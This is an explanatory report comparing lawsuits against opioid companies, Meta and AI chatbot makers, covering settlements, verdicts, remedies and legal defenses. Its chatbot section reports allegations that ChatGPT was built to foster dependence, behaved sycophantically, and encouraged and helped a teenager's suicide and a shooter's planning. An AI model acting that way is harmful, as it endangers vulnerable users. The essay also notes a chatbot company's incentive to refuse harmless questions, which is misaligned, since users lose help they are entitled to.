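On November 5, 2026, after a nine-week trial, a Seattle judge ordered the supermarket company Albertsons to pay Washington State $900 million. The judge found that its pharmacies had regularly broken their own rules for checking prescriptions, according to Law360's *Albertsons, Safeway Owe Wash. $900M Over Opioid Diversion*. The state attorney general had sued under both public nuisance and consumer protection law, so the state had a second legal basis if one failed. The award is larger than the $774 million that Albertsons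 has agreed in principle to pay state and local governments across the country.

The Ohio award may have helped plaintiffs even though a later ruling undermined it. CVS and Walgreens agreed to national settlements three months after the award, and two years before that ruling. The companies had other reasons to settle, including the cost of defending thousands of cases. But a plaintiff with an uncertain legal theory has good reason to settle before the state's highest court rules on it.

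### What the companies agreed to

In July 2021 the three largest drug distributors, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, agreed to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years. Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $5 billion over nine years. CVS and Walgreens later settled for about $5 billion each, and Retail TouchPoints' *Albertsons Settles National Opioid Claims for $774 Million* puts Walmart's settlement at $3.1 billion. Federal cases against the pharmacies took longer. Walmart agreed to pay $50 million in August 2026, and CVS agreed to pay $315 million in October (PBS News' *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026).

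Before the settlement, each distributor could see only its own shipments, so a pharmacy could obtain a suspicious quantity of pills by splitting the order among several suppliers. The settlement addresses this by requiring the distributors to fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their data and shares it with state regulators, whereas at Purdue the information had stayed inside the company. The distributors must also limit each pharmacy's orders, block and report suspicious ones, and accept an outside monitor.

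Johnson & Johnson promised to stop selling opioids, but it had already ended its US opioid sales in 2020.

### Purdue after the Supreme Court

Purdue filed for bankruptcy in 2019. Its original plan would have shielded the Sacklers from civil suits in exchange for up to $6 billion, although they had not filed themselves. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that a bankruptcy court could not cancel claims against the family without the claimants' consent.

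The ruling delayed payment but may have helped the plaintiffs get a better deal. Under the new plan the Sacklers will pay $6.5 billion to $7 billion, and anyone willing to accept a smaller share can keep the right to sue them. More than 99% of voting creditors supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. A judge confirmed the plan in November 2025, and it took effect on May 1, 2026 (Purdue Pharma, *Notice of Plan Effectiveness*, 2026). The family owed $1.5 billion that day, and will owe another $500 million in each of the next two years and $400 million in 2029. In October a judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, the proceeds of which will go to the settlement (Colliander, *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas*, 2026).

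Purdue's owners lost the company nineteen years after the first guilty plea. Its business now belongs to Knoa Pharma, which is owned by a nonprofit foundation and will also supply drugs that treat addiction and reverse overdoses.

The criminal penalties were smaller than they looked. The 2020 plea deal included a $2 billion forfeiture, but the Justice Department agreed to credit up to $1.775 billion for value that the bankruptcy would deliver to state and local governments, leaving $225 million to pay. The separate $3.5 billion fine became an unsecured claim in the bankruptcy, alongside other creditors' claims.

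Individual victims can share up to $865 million. Many no longer have the prescription records they need to qualify, according to KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal*. About 40% of individual claims had been rejected by the end of April 2026 (NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor*).

### Prescriptions fell first

Opioid prescribing in the United States peaked in 2012, at about 81 prescriptions per 100 people, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It had dropped to about 43 by 2020. The distributors' settlement took effect in 2022, so its conduct rules cannot have caused that fall. Earlier suits and the 2007 plea may have made some companies and doctors more careful, but many other things were changing. States set up databases that let doctors see what else a patient had received, and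 they shut down clinics that sold prescriptions for cash, while insurers tightened their rules.

The CDC also published a guideline in March 2016 that urged doctors to prescribe fewer opioids for chronic pain. Bohnert, Guy and Losby (2018) found that the monthly prescribing rate had been falling by about 23 prescriptions per 100,000 people each month before the guideline, and fell by about 57 each month afterwards. They had no comparison group, so other changes in 2016 could account for some of the difference. But the faster decline began well before the mass litigation, since their data stop in December 2017, the month the federal cases went to Cleveland.

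Opioid prescriptions fell, but overdose deaths from all drugs rose from about 41,000 in 2012 to more than 106,000 in 2021, as users moved to heroin and then to illicit fentanyl. Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) studied what happened after Purdue made OxyContin harder to abuse in August 2010. Heroin deaths began to climb the next month, and climbed faster in places where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get. They estimated that for every prescription opioid death the new pill prevented, one more person died from heroin.

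Plaintiffs in a design defect case ask for this kind of change. It might have saved lives if it had come before so many people were addicted. Overdose deaths have since fallen, to about 80,000 in 2024. Settlement money has paid for treatment and for naloxone, which reverses overdoses, but the effect of that spending is hard to separate from the effect of changes in the illicit drug supply.

### Why companies overcorrect

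A distributor that ships pills to a corrupt pharmacy may face a ruinous lawsuit. If it refuses a legitimate order, it loses a small profit, and the patient bears most of the harm. Let *p* be the chance that an order is going to illegal use, *L* what the distributor would have to pay if so, and *m* its profit on the order. It does better to refuse whenever

*p* × *L* > *m*

Suppose an order would earn a distributor $500 but has a 1% chance of being illegitimate and creating $1 million in liability. The expected liability is $10,000, so the distributor refuses the order, even though 99 out of 100 such orders are legitimate. The distributor's calculation doesn't include the patients' pain, because few patients sue over a refusal and the harm is hard to prove. A chatbot company has a similar incentive to refuse to answer harmless questions about drugs or suicide.

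The New York Times reported in March 2023 that distributors had cut off or limited pharmacies' supplies after the settlement, and that patients were struggling to get drugs for pain, anxiety and attention deficit disorder. The limits applied to controlled substances in general, including drugs that had nothing to do with the opioid suits. Pharmacists often couldn't find out how close they were to a limit because the settlement restricts what distributors may tell them. The restriction is meant to keep pharmacies from getting around the limits.

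Doctors had become more cautious before the settlements. In a study by Lagisetty and colleagues (2019), researchers called 194 primary care clinics in Michigan, posing as the adult child of a patient who already took opioids for chronic pain. About 41% said they would not prescribe opioids to the new patient. Agnoli and colleagues (2021) studied more than 113,000 patients on stable, long-term doses. Patients whose doctors reduced the dose had about 68% more overdoses and more than twice as many mental health crises as those whose dose was not reduced. Some doctors may have cut the dose because a patient was already in trouble, which would exaggerate the effect. In 2022 the CDC revised its opioid prescribing guideline and warned against applying it as a rigid limit.

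Fear of lawsuits was only one influence on these doctors, along with the guideline, state laws and the risk of losing their licenses. The distributors' limits are easier to trace to litigation, because the settlement required them.

### Where the money is going

The states' lawyers knew how little tobacco money had gone to reducing smoking, so the settlement with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson requires governments to spend at least 85% of the money on addressing the opioid crisis and includes a long list of approved uses. Its reporting rules are weaker, because governments have to report what they spend on other things, but the national agreement does not require them to publish a full account of their spending on the crisis.

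KFF Health News, Johns Hopkins University and the nonprofit Shatterproof tried to trace the more than $6 billion that states and local governments received in 2022 and 2023. They found that governments had spent or committed about a third and set aside another third. They could not trace the rest because many places had published no reports. Most of the spending they could identify went to treatment and other recognized responses, but some went to police equipment with a doubtful connection to addiction.

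A government can also obey the 85% rule without adding any services. If a city already spends $10 million a year on addiction treatment, it can pay for that with settlement money and spend its own $10 million elsewhere. The national settlements do not forbid this, though some states have banned it. Washington, D.C.'s budget plan for fiscal 2027 set off a dispute over the practice. *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money* (Spears and Pattani, 2026) describes that dispute as part of a national debate.

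## What have the social media lawsuits won?

In 2026 two juries found Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, liable for harm to young users. That August the company agreed to limit how long American teenagers can spend on both apps and to pay up to $17.1 billion to most of the states. This settlement changes the product itself, unlike the tobacco settlement, which restricted how cigarettes were marketed. But the best-known limits on Meta could end after five years, and researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes.

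### Suing over the design

Section 230 stopped most early suits. A parent whose child had watched videos about self-harm could not hold the platform responsible for what users had posted. Lawyers therefore began suing over things the companies had built themselves, such as infinite scroll, constant notifications and weak age checks.

*Lemmon v. Snap* set an important precedent in 2021. Parents had sued the maker of Snapchat after a fatal high-speed crash, alleging that a filter displaying the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the case proceed because their claim concerned Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product and did not depend on anything a user had posted.

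Two California judges then applied this idea to thousands of social media cases and reached different conclusions. In November 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal cases in Oakland, asked whether a company could fix each alleged defect without changing what it published. She found that better age checks, parental controls and an easier way to delete an account met that test. Ending the endless feed and adding default time limits or overnight blocks did not, because these changes would mean showing users less of what other people had posted.

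Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the state cases in Los Angeles, had taken a broader view a month earlier. She let negligence claims go ahead over features, such as endless scrolling, that allegedly cause compulsive use regardless of what the user is looking at. But she rejected the product liability claims, ruling that a social media platform is not a product in the legal sense.

The distinction between design and content is hard to maintain in practice, since an endless feed holds a teenager's attention only if the posts in it are interesting. The states could avoid some of this difficulty because they sued Meta over its business practices and alleged misrepresentations as well as its design (Fortune, 2026), and a company's own claims about safety are not user content. California's lawyer told the jury that Meta's business was to "hook" users, "hold" them, "harvest" their data and "hide"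 the harm.

### The first verdicts

The first Los Angeles trial concerned a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. Kuhl told the jurors not to hold the remaining companies liable for the content she had seen, and Meta argued that her mental health problems came from a difficult home life. Her lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in her problems, but not that the apps were the only cause or the main one. In March 2026 the jury awarded her $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

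New Mexico won far more that month without having to prove what caused any one child's illness. A Santa Fe jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and ordered it to pay $375 million, or $5,000 per violation. In August a judge ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million into a fund to repair the harm to young people. That brought the total to about $942 million, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*.

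Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict. The nuisance award may be more vulnerable than the $375 million award, because the highest courts of several states, including Oklahoma and Ohio, rejected similar claims against opioid companies after trial judges or juries had accepted them. The $375 million award is based on consumer protection law instead. In April, Meta also threatened to withdraw its apps from New Mexico rather than comply with the court's order.

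Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap have settled some other cases, including claims by school districts that want the companies to pay for helping students. Thousands more were pending in late August, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026).

### Seventeen billion or eighteen?

The states' federal case against Meta went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey brought the consumer protection claims, and 29 states accused Meta of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent (The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026)). The four states sought roughly $200 billion in penalties.

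Eight days later, the two sides asked Gonzalez Rogers to approve a consent judgment. They had negotiated for more than two years, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026). The judge had to decide whether the deal was fair, reasonable and lawful, a much less demanding standard than whether it was the best way to protect children. She spent the morning questioning the lawyers, and the Daily Journal reports that she worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents could not or would not supervise them. She approved the settlement the same day (MLex's *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval* (2026)).

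News reports valued Meta's settlement at $17 billion or $18 billion, depending mainly on whether they included Texas. Meta (2026) counted 52 attorneys general and about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion is guaranteed and $5.3 billion depends on its competitors. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) counts 51, excluding Texas, which announced its own deal for more than $1 billion the same day, according to ComplexDiscovery. Without Texas, about $12.1 billion is guaranteed and about $5 billion is conditional (Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*). Florida and New Mexico are not part of either deal.

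Meta will pay in installments over ten years, which makes the settlement cost less than the headline figure. Ten yearly payments of $1.27 billion, starting now and discounted at 5% a year, are worth a little over $10 billion today. Meta told investors to expect a charge of about $10 billion. The states must also report at least half of the money as restitution or remediation, which companies can generally deduct from taxable income.

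Julie Scelfo, who founded Mothers Against Media Addiction, told Gioino that the sum was inadequate compared with the tobacco settlement. The sum is about 1% of Meta's market value. The tobacco companies promised the states an average of more than $8 billion a year for the first 25 years, while Meta has guaranteed about $1.2 billion a year for ten. The agreement lists permitted uses for the money, such as crisis lines, but doesn't require any of them, according to PPC Land, and restricts the states' spending less than the main opioid settlement does.

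### Two hours a day

Under the agreement, users aged 13 to 17 get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can lift the limit. The apps will also block them from midnight to 6 a.m. Private messages are exempt from both rules, and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two hours. Meta will mute most notifications overnight and during school hours, and interrupt teenagers with reminders as they approach the limit.

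Other terms deal with how teenagers compare themselves with others. Meta will hide like counts on posts by default and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours.

Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 protected companies from private claims over missing time limits and overnight blocks. The states therefore won two changes by agreement that they might not have won at trial. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, notes a related complaint that some of the terms would violate the First Amendment if a legislature imposed them. The settlement avoids that objection because Meta consented to the terms, as the tobacco companies did to theirs.

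Meta admitted no wrongdoing and no appeals court ruled on the states' theory, which puts later plaintiffs at a disadvantage. Individuals and school districts can continue their own suits but can't cite the settlement as proof that the law is on their side.

The limits leave the basic design of the apps in place. Teenagers may choose a chronological feed of posts from people they follow, and may turn off autoplay, but the personalized feed remains the default. The agreement doesn't restrict infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix (2026) for *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law said the agreement relies too much on parents and does too little about algorithms designed to keep children from leaving. Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, called the overnight block the most significant change anyone had yet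 won from Meta, but it wanted recommendation algorithms turned off by default.

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that his state had already secured a ban on romantic and sexualized conversations between Meta's AI chatbots and minors, along with stronger protection against adults who target children in private messages. Torrez still called the national settlement historic, though it includes no such chatbot ban. A state that goes to trial alone may get stricter terms, but they apply only in that state and may not survive an appeal.

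### Checking everyone's age

Meta can't apply these rules without knowing who is under 18, so it has agreed to check the age of every Facebook and Instagram user in the participating states within a year, using its own technology or a vendor's. If someone opens an account and has not gone through a check after 14 days, Meta will treat them as a teenager.

The agreement caps how often an age check may mistake a teenager for an adult. For methods that Meta buys from vendors, the limit is 3% of users aged 13 to 15 and 10% of those aged 16 and 17. For the same age groups, Meta's own methods may miss 7% and 14% in the first year, and 5% and 10% after two years. The share of teenagers who pass as adults may be higher, because the caps exclude anyone who deliberately beats the check. Gioino mentions children who have drawn on facial hair to fool age-estimation software.

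The opposite mistake, classing adults as teenagers, has no cap. If a check made that mistake with 2% of 100 million adults, 2 million people would have to appeal or accept the limits. The opioid distributors had a similar one-sided incentive and responded by refusing legitimate orders. Meta has more reason to be careful, since it loses advertising revenue whenever it shuts an adult out after two hours.

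EFF (2026), a digital rights group, argues that the age checks threaten everyone's anonymity and require Meta to collect more information about its users, when the states should have pushed it to collect less. Meta must delete most of the data it gathers for the checks within "a reasonable period of time," which the agreement does not define.

EFF also points out that for a teenager to get more than two hours, a parent has to link accounts, and can then see the usernames of everyone the teenager exchanges messages with. This will be reasonable supervision for some teenagers, but it could be dangerous for one who is hiding a relationship or a religious doubt from a hostile family.

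The agreement also requires Meta to keep limiting what teenagers can see, under rules based on its existing policies. According to EFF, Meta has used its restricted goods policy to justify removing information about abortion medication. State attorneys general can now go to court if they think Meta is applying the rules too loosely. EFF fears that some will use this power against posts about sexuality and reproductive health, and that Meta will have given up its First Amendment defense.

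### The auditor

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years. Meta and a committee of up to six attorney general offices must agree on the auditor. The auditor can interview staff, inspect systems, examine raw data and take concerns directly to the committee. This access should make it harder for Meta to withhold information from the states, as Purdue did from its regulator.

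If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are not binding. The states can ask a court to enforce the agreement itself.

The public will learn less than the states do. Jeff Allen of the nonprofit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states will apparently have to keep the full reports confidential, so parents won't be able to examine the data. The public will get summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

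Arturo Béjar, a former Meta safety leader who testified for the states, wants Meta to have "effectiveness obligations" based on whether fewer young people come to harm. Most of the settlement's current terms only require Meta to install a feature. Meta complies if it shows every reminder on schedule, even if teenagers dismiss them all. Béjar also argues that someone other than Meta should measure the harm young people experience. The settlement creates an independent research foundation, and Meta will give it data from users who consent, but those users may differ from the teenagers most at risk.

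### Terms that depend on TikTok and YouTube

Most of the agreement lasts ten years, but Meta has committed to the daily limit and overnight block for only five. Both will last all ten if Meta's main competitors accept similar rules. The overnight block would then extend to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the daily limit would become one hour per app. That limit would take an hour a day from a teenager who uses only Instagram, but nothing from one who splits the time equally between Instagram and Facebook.

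Meta will release the last $5.3 billion only if its competitors YouTube and TikTok adopt time limits, overnight blocks and age checks, and each pays the states a matching sum. Half of the $5.3 billion depends on each company. Bansal and Hendrix include Snap among the companies that must accept equivalent rules, but Meta's announcement mentions only YouTube and TikTok. The companies could accept the rules voluntarily or in a settlement, or a new law could impose them.

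If YouTube and TikTok both agreed, the states would collect about $5.3 billion from each of the three companies, or nearly $16 billion in all. That is more than Meta has guaranteed, so the states have a strong reason to sue the other two. Meta would also benefit, because teenagers who run out of time on Instagram could no longer switch to a competitor with looser rules. Cigarette makers outside the tobacco settlement posed a similar problem.

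Meta calls its terms "a new industry standard" and has published an open letter urging the other companies to adopt them. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee turned whistleblower, agrees that they could become something close to a national baseline, but asks why it took a lawsuit to get Meta there. Platformer is harsher, arguing that Congress rather than the companies should decide when apps may bother teenagers at night. Calvert reports that other critics see the deal as regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its whole industry's rules to suit itself.

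A new app could undo the arrangement even if every current competitor joined. If it attracted at least 5 million teenagers for 30 minutes a day, four months in a row, the condition of industry-wide adoption might no longer be met. Unlike the tobacco settlement, this one provides for new products, but it does so by relaxing the rules for Meta rather than extending them to the newcomer.

### Will the protections work?

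Meta's earlier protections give some reason for doubt. In 2024 the company introduced Teen Accounts on Instagram, with automatic privacy settings and limits on who could contact a young user. For *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), Béjar, academic researchers and campaign groups created test accounts and tried to get past 47 of Instagram's safety tools. They judged that 30 were ineffective or no longer existed, nine worked with limitations and eight worked as Meta had described. One filter against bullying let through abusive phrases that Meta had used to advertise it.

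Meta said the report misrepresented its tools. Several of the people behind it were campaigning against the company, and a test account can show that a filter fails but not how often real teenagers encounter the failure. But the tools that passed included two kinds that the settlement relies on heavily: muting notifications at night and requiring parents to approve changes to a child's settings. Simple restrictions on time and access may be easier to make reliable than software that has to recognize abuse.

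Default limits also cover teenagers whose parents never turn on voluntary controls. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on at the end of 2022. The new limits apply unless a parent switches them off, but they will miss teenagers who successfully lie about their age or open a second account that Meta fails to connect with the first.

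Even limits that work perfectly will help only if time on these apps is harmful, and the evidence is mixed. A 2023 review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Orben and Przybylski (2019) used surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that their use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A small average association can hide serious harm to a minority, and surveys like these can't easily show whether phone use makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use their phones more.

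Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) were better able to separate cause from effect because Facebook opened to American colleges one group at a time between 2004 and 2006. They compared students who already had access with similar students who did not. Access worsened an index of mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, a small but real average effect. However, the students were older than the teenagers in the lawsuits and used a website that had no infinite scroll and no algorithm to choose what they saw.

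None of these studies isolates the features that the plaintiffs blame. The lawsuits had to separate design from content to get past Section 230, while most researchers have measured social media use as a whole. After weeks of testimony about one woman's life, a jury can decide that design was a substantial factor in her illness, but the states can't learn from that verdict how much healthier a two-hour limit will make millions of teenagers.

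South Korea tried something close to the overnight block. From 2011, a national law barred children under 16 from online games between midnight and 6 a.m., the same hours Meta has accepted. Choi and colleagues (2018) used annual surveys of Korean adolescents and found that the law had little practical effect on how long they spent online or how much they slept. The law covered computer games but exempted most phone games. South Korea abolished it at the start of 2022.

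## What do the chatbot lawsuits claim, and are they like the earlier cases?

By early December 2026, chatbot companies had settled with several families and lost some preliminary rulings, but no jury had decided whether a chatbot caused a death. The plaintiffs took most of their legal claims from the social media cases. They have much better evidence than the plaintiffs in those cases of what the product did to each user, because the conversations were saved word for word. But OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o, the model that most of the chatbot plaintiffs blame.

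### From one family to nine states

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, eight months after her son's death. She also sued Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. The companies argued that the First Amendment protected what the chatbot had told her son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She let Garcia's product liability claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas in its output. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. The terms are secret, and no appeals court will now review Conway's ruling.

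Matthew and Maria Raine brought the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Seven more suits followed in November. Tech Justice Law filed them jointly with the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that began in 2021 by suing over social media's effects on young people. Four of the seven concerned deaths, and in the other three, people sued over their own psychological injuries.

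The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued by a San Francisco judge on February 3, grouped twelve suits under the title ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. OpenAI supported the grouping. The Raines and First County Bank opposed it. The bank represents the estate of a woman whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The judge also paused all twelve cases until a coordinating judge took over. The pause delayed the oldest cases the most, which may explain the Raines' objection.

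The suits have since become more varied. Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more on October 14, one over the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law (2026)), and expect them to join the San Francisco group. A mother and her two children filed a proposed class action over OpenAI's collection of children's data. In another California case, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled their daughter's epilepsy (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Some suits overlap. The estate of the son in the First County Bank case has sued OpenAI separately in federal court, and in March OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss that suit as a copy of the bank's (Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*).

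In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and 42 states subpoenaed the company. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on October 14. These eight states share outside lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints. Nine state courts may now rule on much the same claims. OpenAI has to win all nine cases to defeat the legal theory, and an early loss could raise the price of settling with everyone. The October cases are still at the pleading stage.

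### What the Raines allege

The Raines make seven legal claims in Edelson PC's *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), and most of the later private suits follow the same pattern. They mainly allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users emotionally dependent. They cite its memory of personal details, its imitation of human empathy, its sycophancy, and replies that encouraged another message. They say Adam first used ChatGPT for homework help, came to treat it as his closest confidant, and received encouragement and practical help with suicide from it when he needed someone to intervene.

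They call these features design defects and also allege that the company failed to warn users or parents about dependence. They bring both claims under strict product liability and under negligence, so that the case can continue if a judge decides ChatGPT is not a product.

The Raines allege that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, brought forward the May 2024 launch to beat Google, overruled staff who objected, and cut months of planned safety testing to a week. This alleged conduct matters more to negligence than to strict liability, which doesn't depend on how careful the maker was. It matters most to punitive damages, which require the Raines to show that OpenAI consciously disregarded the danger.

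The Raines' most unusual claim uses California's unfair competition law. They argue that a person who had said what ChatGPT said to Adam could face prosecution for encouraging a suicide, and that the chatbot was in effect practicing psychotherapy without a license. A court that accepted the second argument could apply it to any chatbot that responds to a user's distress, even if it responds well.

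The Raines want eight changes to ChatGPT. OpenAI would have to verify users' ages, require parental consent and offer parental controls, tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and stop marketing to minors without safety disclosures. ChatGPT would have to refuse questions about methods of self-harm, with no way for users to get around the refusal, end conversations that turned to those methods, and display warnings about dependence. An independent monitor would audit compliance every quarter. The Raines also ask the court to make OpenAI delete models and data derived from conversations with minors that lacked proper safeguards, and keep auditable records of where its training data comes from.

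None of these ten orders would require longer testing before a release or a less sycophantic model, although the Raines blame short testing and sycophancy for their son's death. A judge can more easily tell whether a company has installed an age check than whether a model flatters people too much. The orders therefore deal mostly with who can use ChatGPT and when it must stop, and much less with how the model behaves in the rest of a conversation.

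The states mainly charge that OpenAI misled the public about safety. They base this partly on safeguards that were easy to get around and on the 12+ or 13+ age rating the company claimed for its app. They also cite bad tax advice and damage to critical thinking, which would be hard to turn into a private injury suit. Bernard and Hendrix think the case strongly resembles the states' case against Meta.

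### When the victims never used ChatGPT

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June but had not told the police, and the shooter opened another. Victims' families, survivors and the provincial government are suing OpenAI in federal court in California, alleging that it was negligent in failing to report what it had seen. Altman has apologized to the town for not alerting the police.

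OpenAI filed dozens of motions in September asking the court to dismiss these suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company argued the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health care and gun laws. Moving the cases could also save OpenAI a great deal of money, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and British Columbia's wrongful death law does not compensate relatives for grief.

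A widow is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which her husband was one of two people killed. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October the two sides were still arguing whether the case should go ahead.

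American law generally doesn't require a business to protect strangers from its customers' crimes. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. That duty depends on the therapist's professional relationship with the patient. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have the stronger argument for extending the duty, because OpenAI had found the account alarming enough to ban.

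A broad duty to report could harm many innocent people. Suppose 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack, and a detection system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging one in 10,000 of everyone else. The police would receive 810 useful reports and about 90,000 false ones. OpenAI would have little reason to reduce the false reports if it could be sued for missing a killer but not for reporting an innocent user. A narrower duty, which applied only after someone at the company had reviewed the account and judged the threat credible, would avoid most of the false reports. But it might discourage the company from reviewing accounts at all.

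### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI and its supporters can argue that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. Product liability law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually refused to extend it to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In Los Angeles, Judge Kuhl reached a similar conclusion about social media platforms. However, the *Winter* court suggested that software might count as a product if it failed to work as designed. Losing this argument would weaken the Raines' case but not end it, because they also allege negligence.

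The First Amendment can also defeat a negligence claim. After a teenager died by suicide while listening to Ozzy Osbourne's music, his parents sued the singer and his record company. A California appeals court rejected their claim in 1988, partly because the songs were protected speech. Eric Goldman, the law professor who doubts that plaintiffs can isolate a single cause, is among those who think chatbot output deserves constitutional protection too. Users have a right to receive information, just as companies have a right to provide it. A company that could be sued over any harmful sentence would stop its chatbot from discussing painful subjects.

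Plaintiffs answer that a song is the same for every listener, whereas ChatGPT wrote its replies for one boy who had told it he was suicidal. A person who privately talked someone into suicide could not easily claim constitutional protection. The widow in Florida has also told the court that the First Amendment does not cover OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Conway left the question open, and an appeals court will probably have to settle it. Section 230 is less of an obstacle here than in the social media cases, because the chatbot writes its own replies. Character.AI did not rely on it when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit.

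On causation, OpenAI says Adam had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025)). Suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally treated it as a deliberate act that breaks the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's highest court held that church counselors had no legal duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. That precedent helps OpenAI if ChatGPT merely failed to get Adam enough help, but much less if a jury finds that the chatbot encouraged him.

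ChatGPT's large user base strengthens the causation defense. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide every year even if the chatbot had no effect. Many of them would have discussed their distress with it beforehand, so a disturbing transcript followed by a death does not show that the chatbot caused the death. But with this many users, a chatbot that changed the risk by only 1% would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year.

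OpenAI also argues that the user misused ChatGPT. Its terms required minors to have a parent's permission, prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm and told users not to bypass its safeguards. Tobacco companies made a similar argument about smokers' choices and won with it for decades. The argument may persuade fewer jurors when the user was 16 and in crisis. Misuse is also a much weaker defense in product liability law if the maker could have foreseen it. OpenAI wrote rules for conversations about suicide, so it foresaw that some users would ask about it.

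The company's most specific defense is that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If a jury accepts that the referrals were clear and timely, it will be hard to argue that the product did nothing to protect him. The Raines say that the chatbot gave a false impression of safety by adding perfunctory references to crisis services while continuing the harmful conversation. The referrals may also be evidence that the system repeatedly detected the danger.

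### Four industries compared

| | Tobacco | Opioids | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof of causation** | Very strong for disease | Strong for addiction, but doctors and illegal drugs complicate it | Disputed, with small average effects | Little population research, but detailed records of each case |
| **Evidence of company knowledge** | Decades of secret documents | Guilty pleas and sales records | Internal research and whistleblowers | Moderation records and staff warnings, mostly still allegations |
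| **Speed of product change** | Decades | Years | Months, though core features last | Months, with whole models replaced |
| **Benefit to ordinary users** | Little | Large for some patients | Moderate | Large and varied |
| **Number of defendants** | Four main manufacturers | Dozens of makers, distributors and pharmacies | Four main companies | One in most cases |
| **Speech protection** | Advertising only | Marketing only | Strong | Unsettled |
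| **Cost of a fix** | Lower sales, as no safe cigarette exists | Lower sales and some untreated pain | Less time on the apps | Low for simple safeguards, unknown for the model's behavior |

Tobacco plaintiffs had by far the best science. If an exposure multiplies the risk of an illness by *RR*, the chance that it caused the illness in a typical exposed patient is roughly

(*RR* − 1) / *RR*

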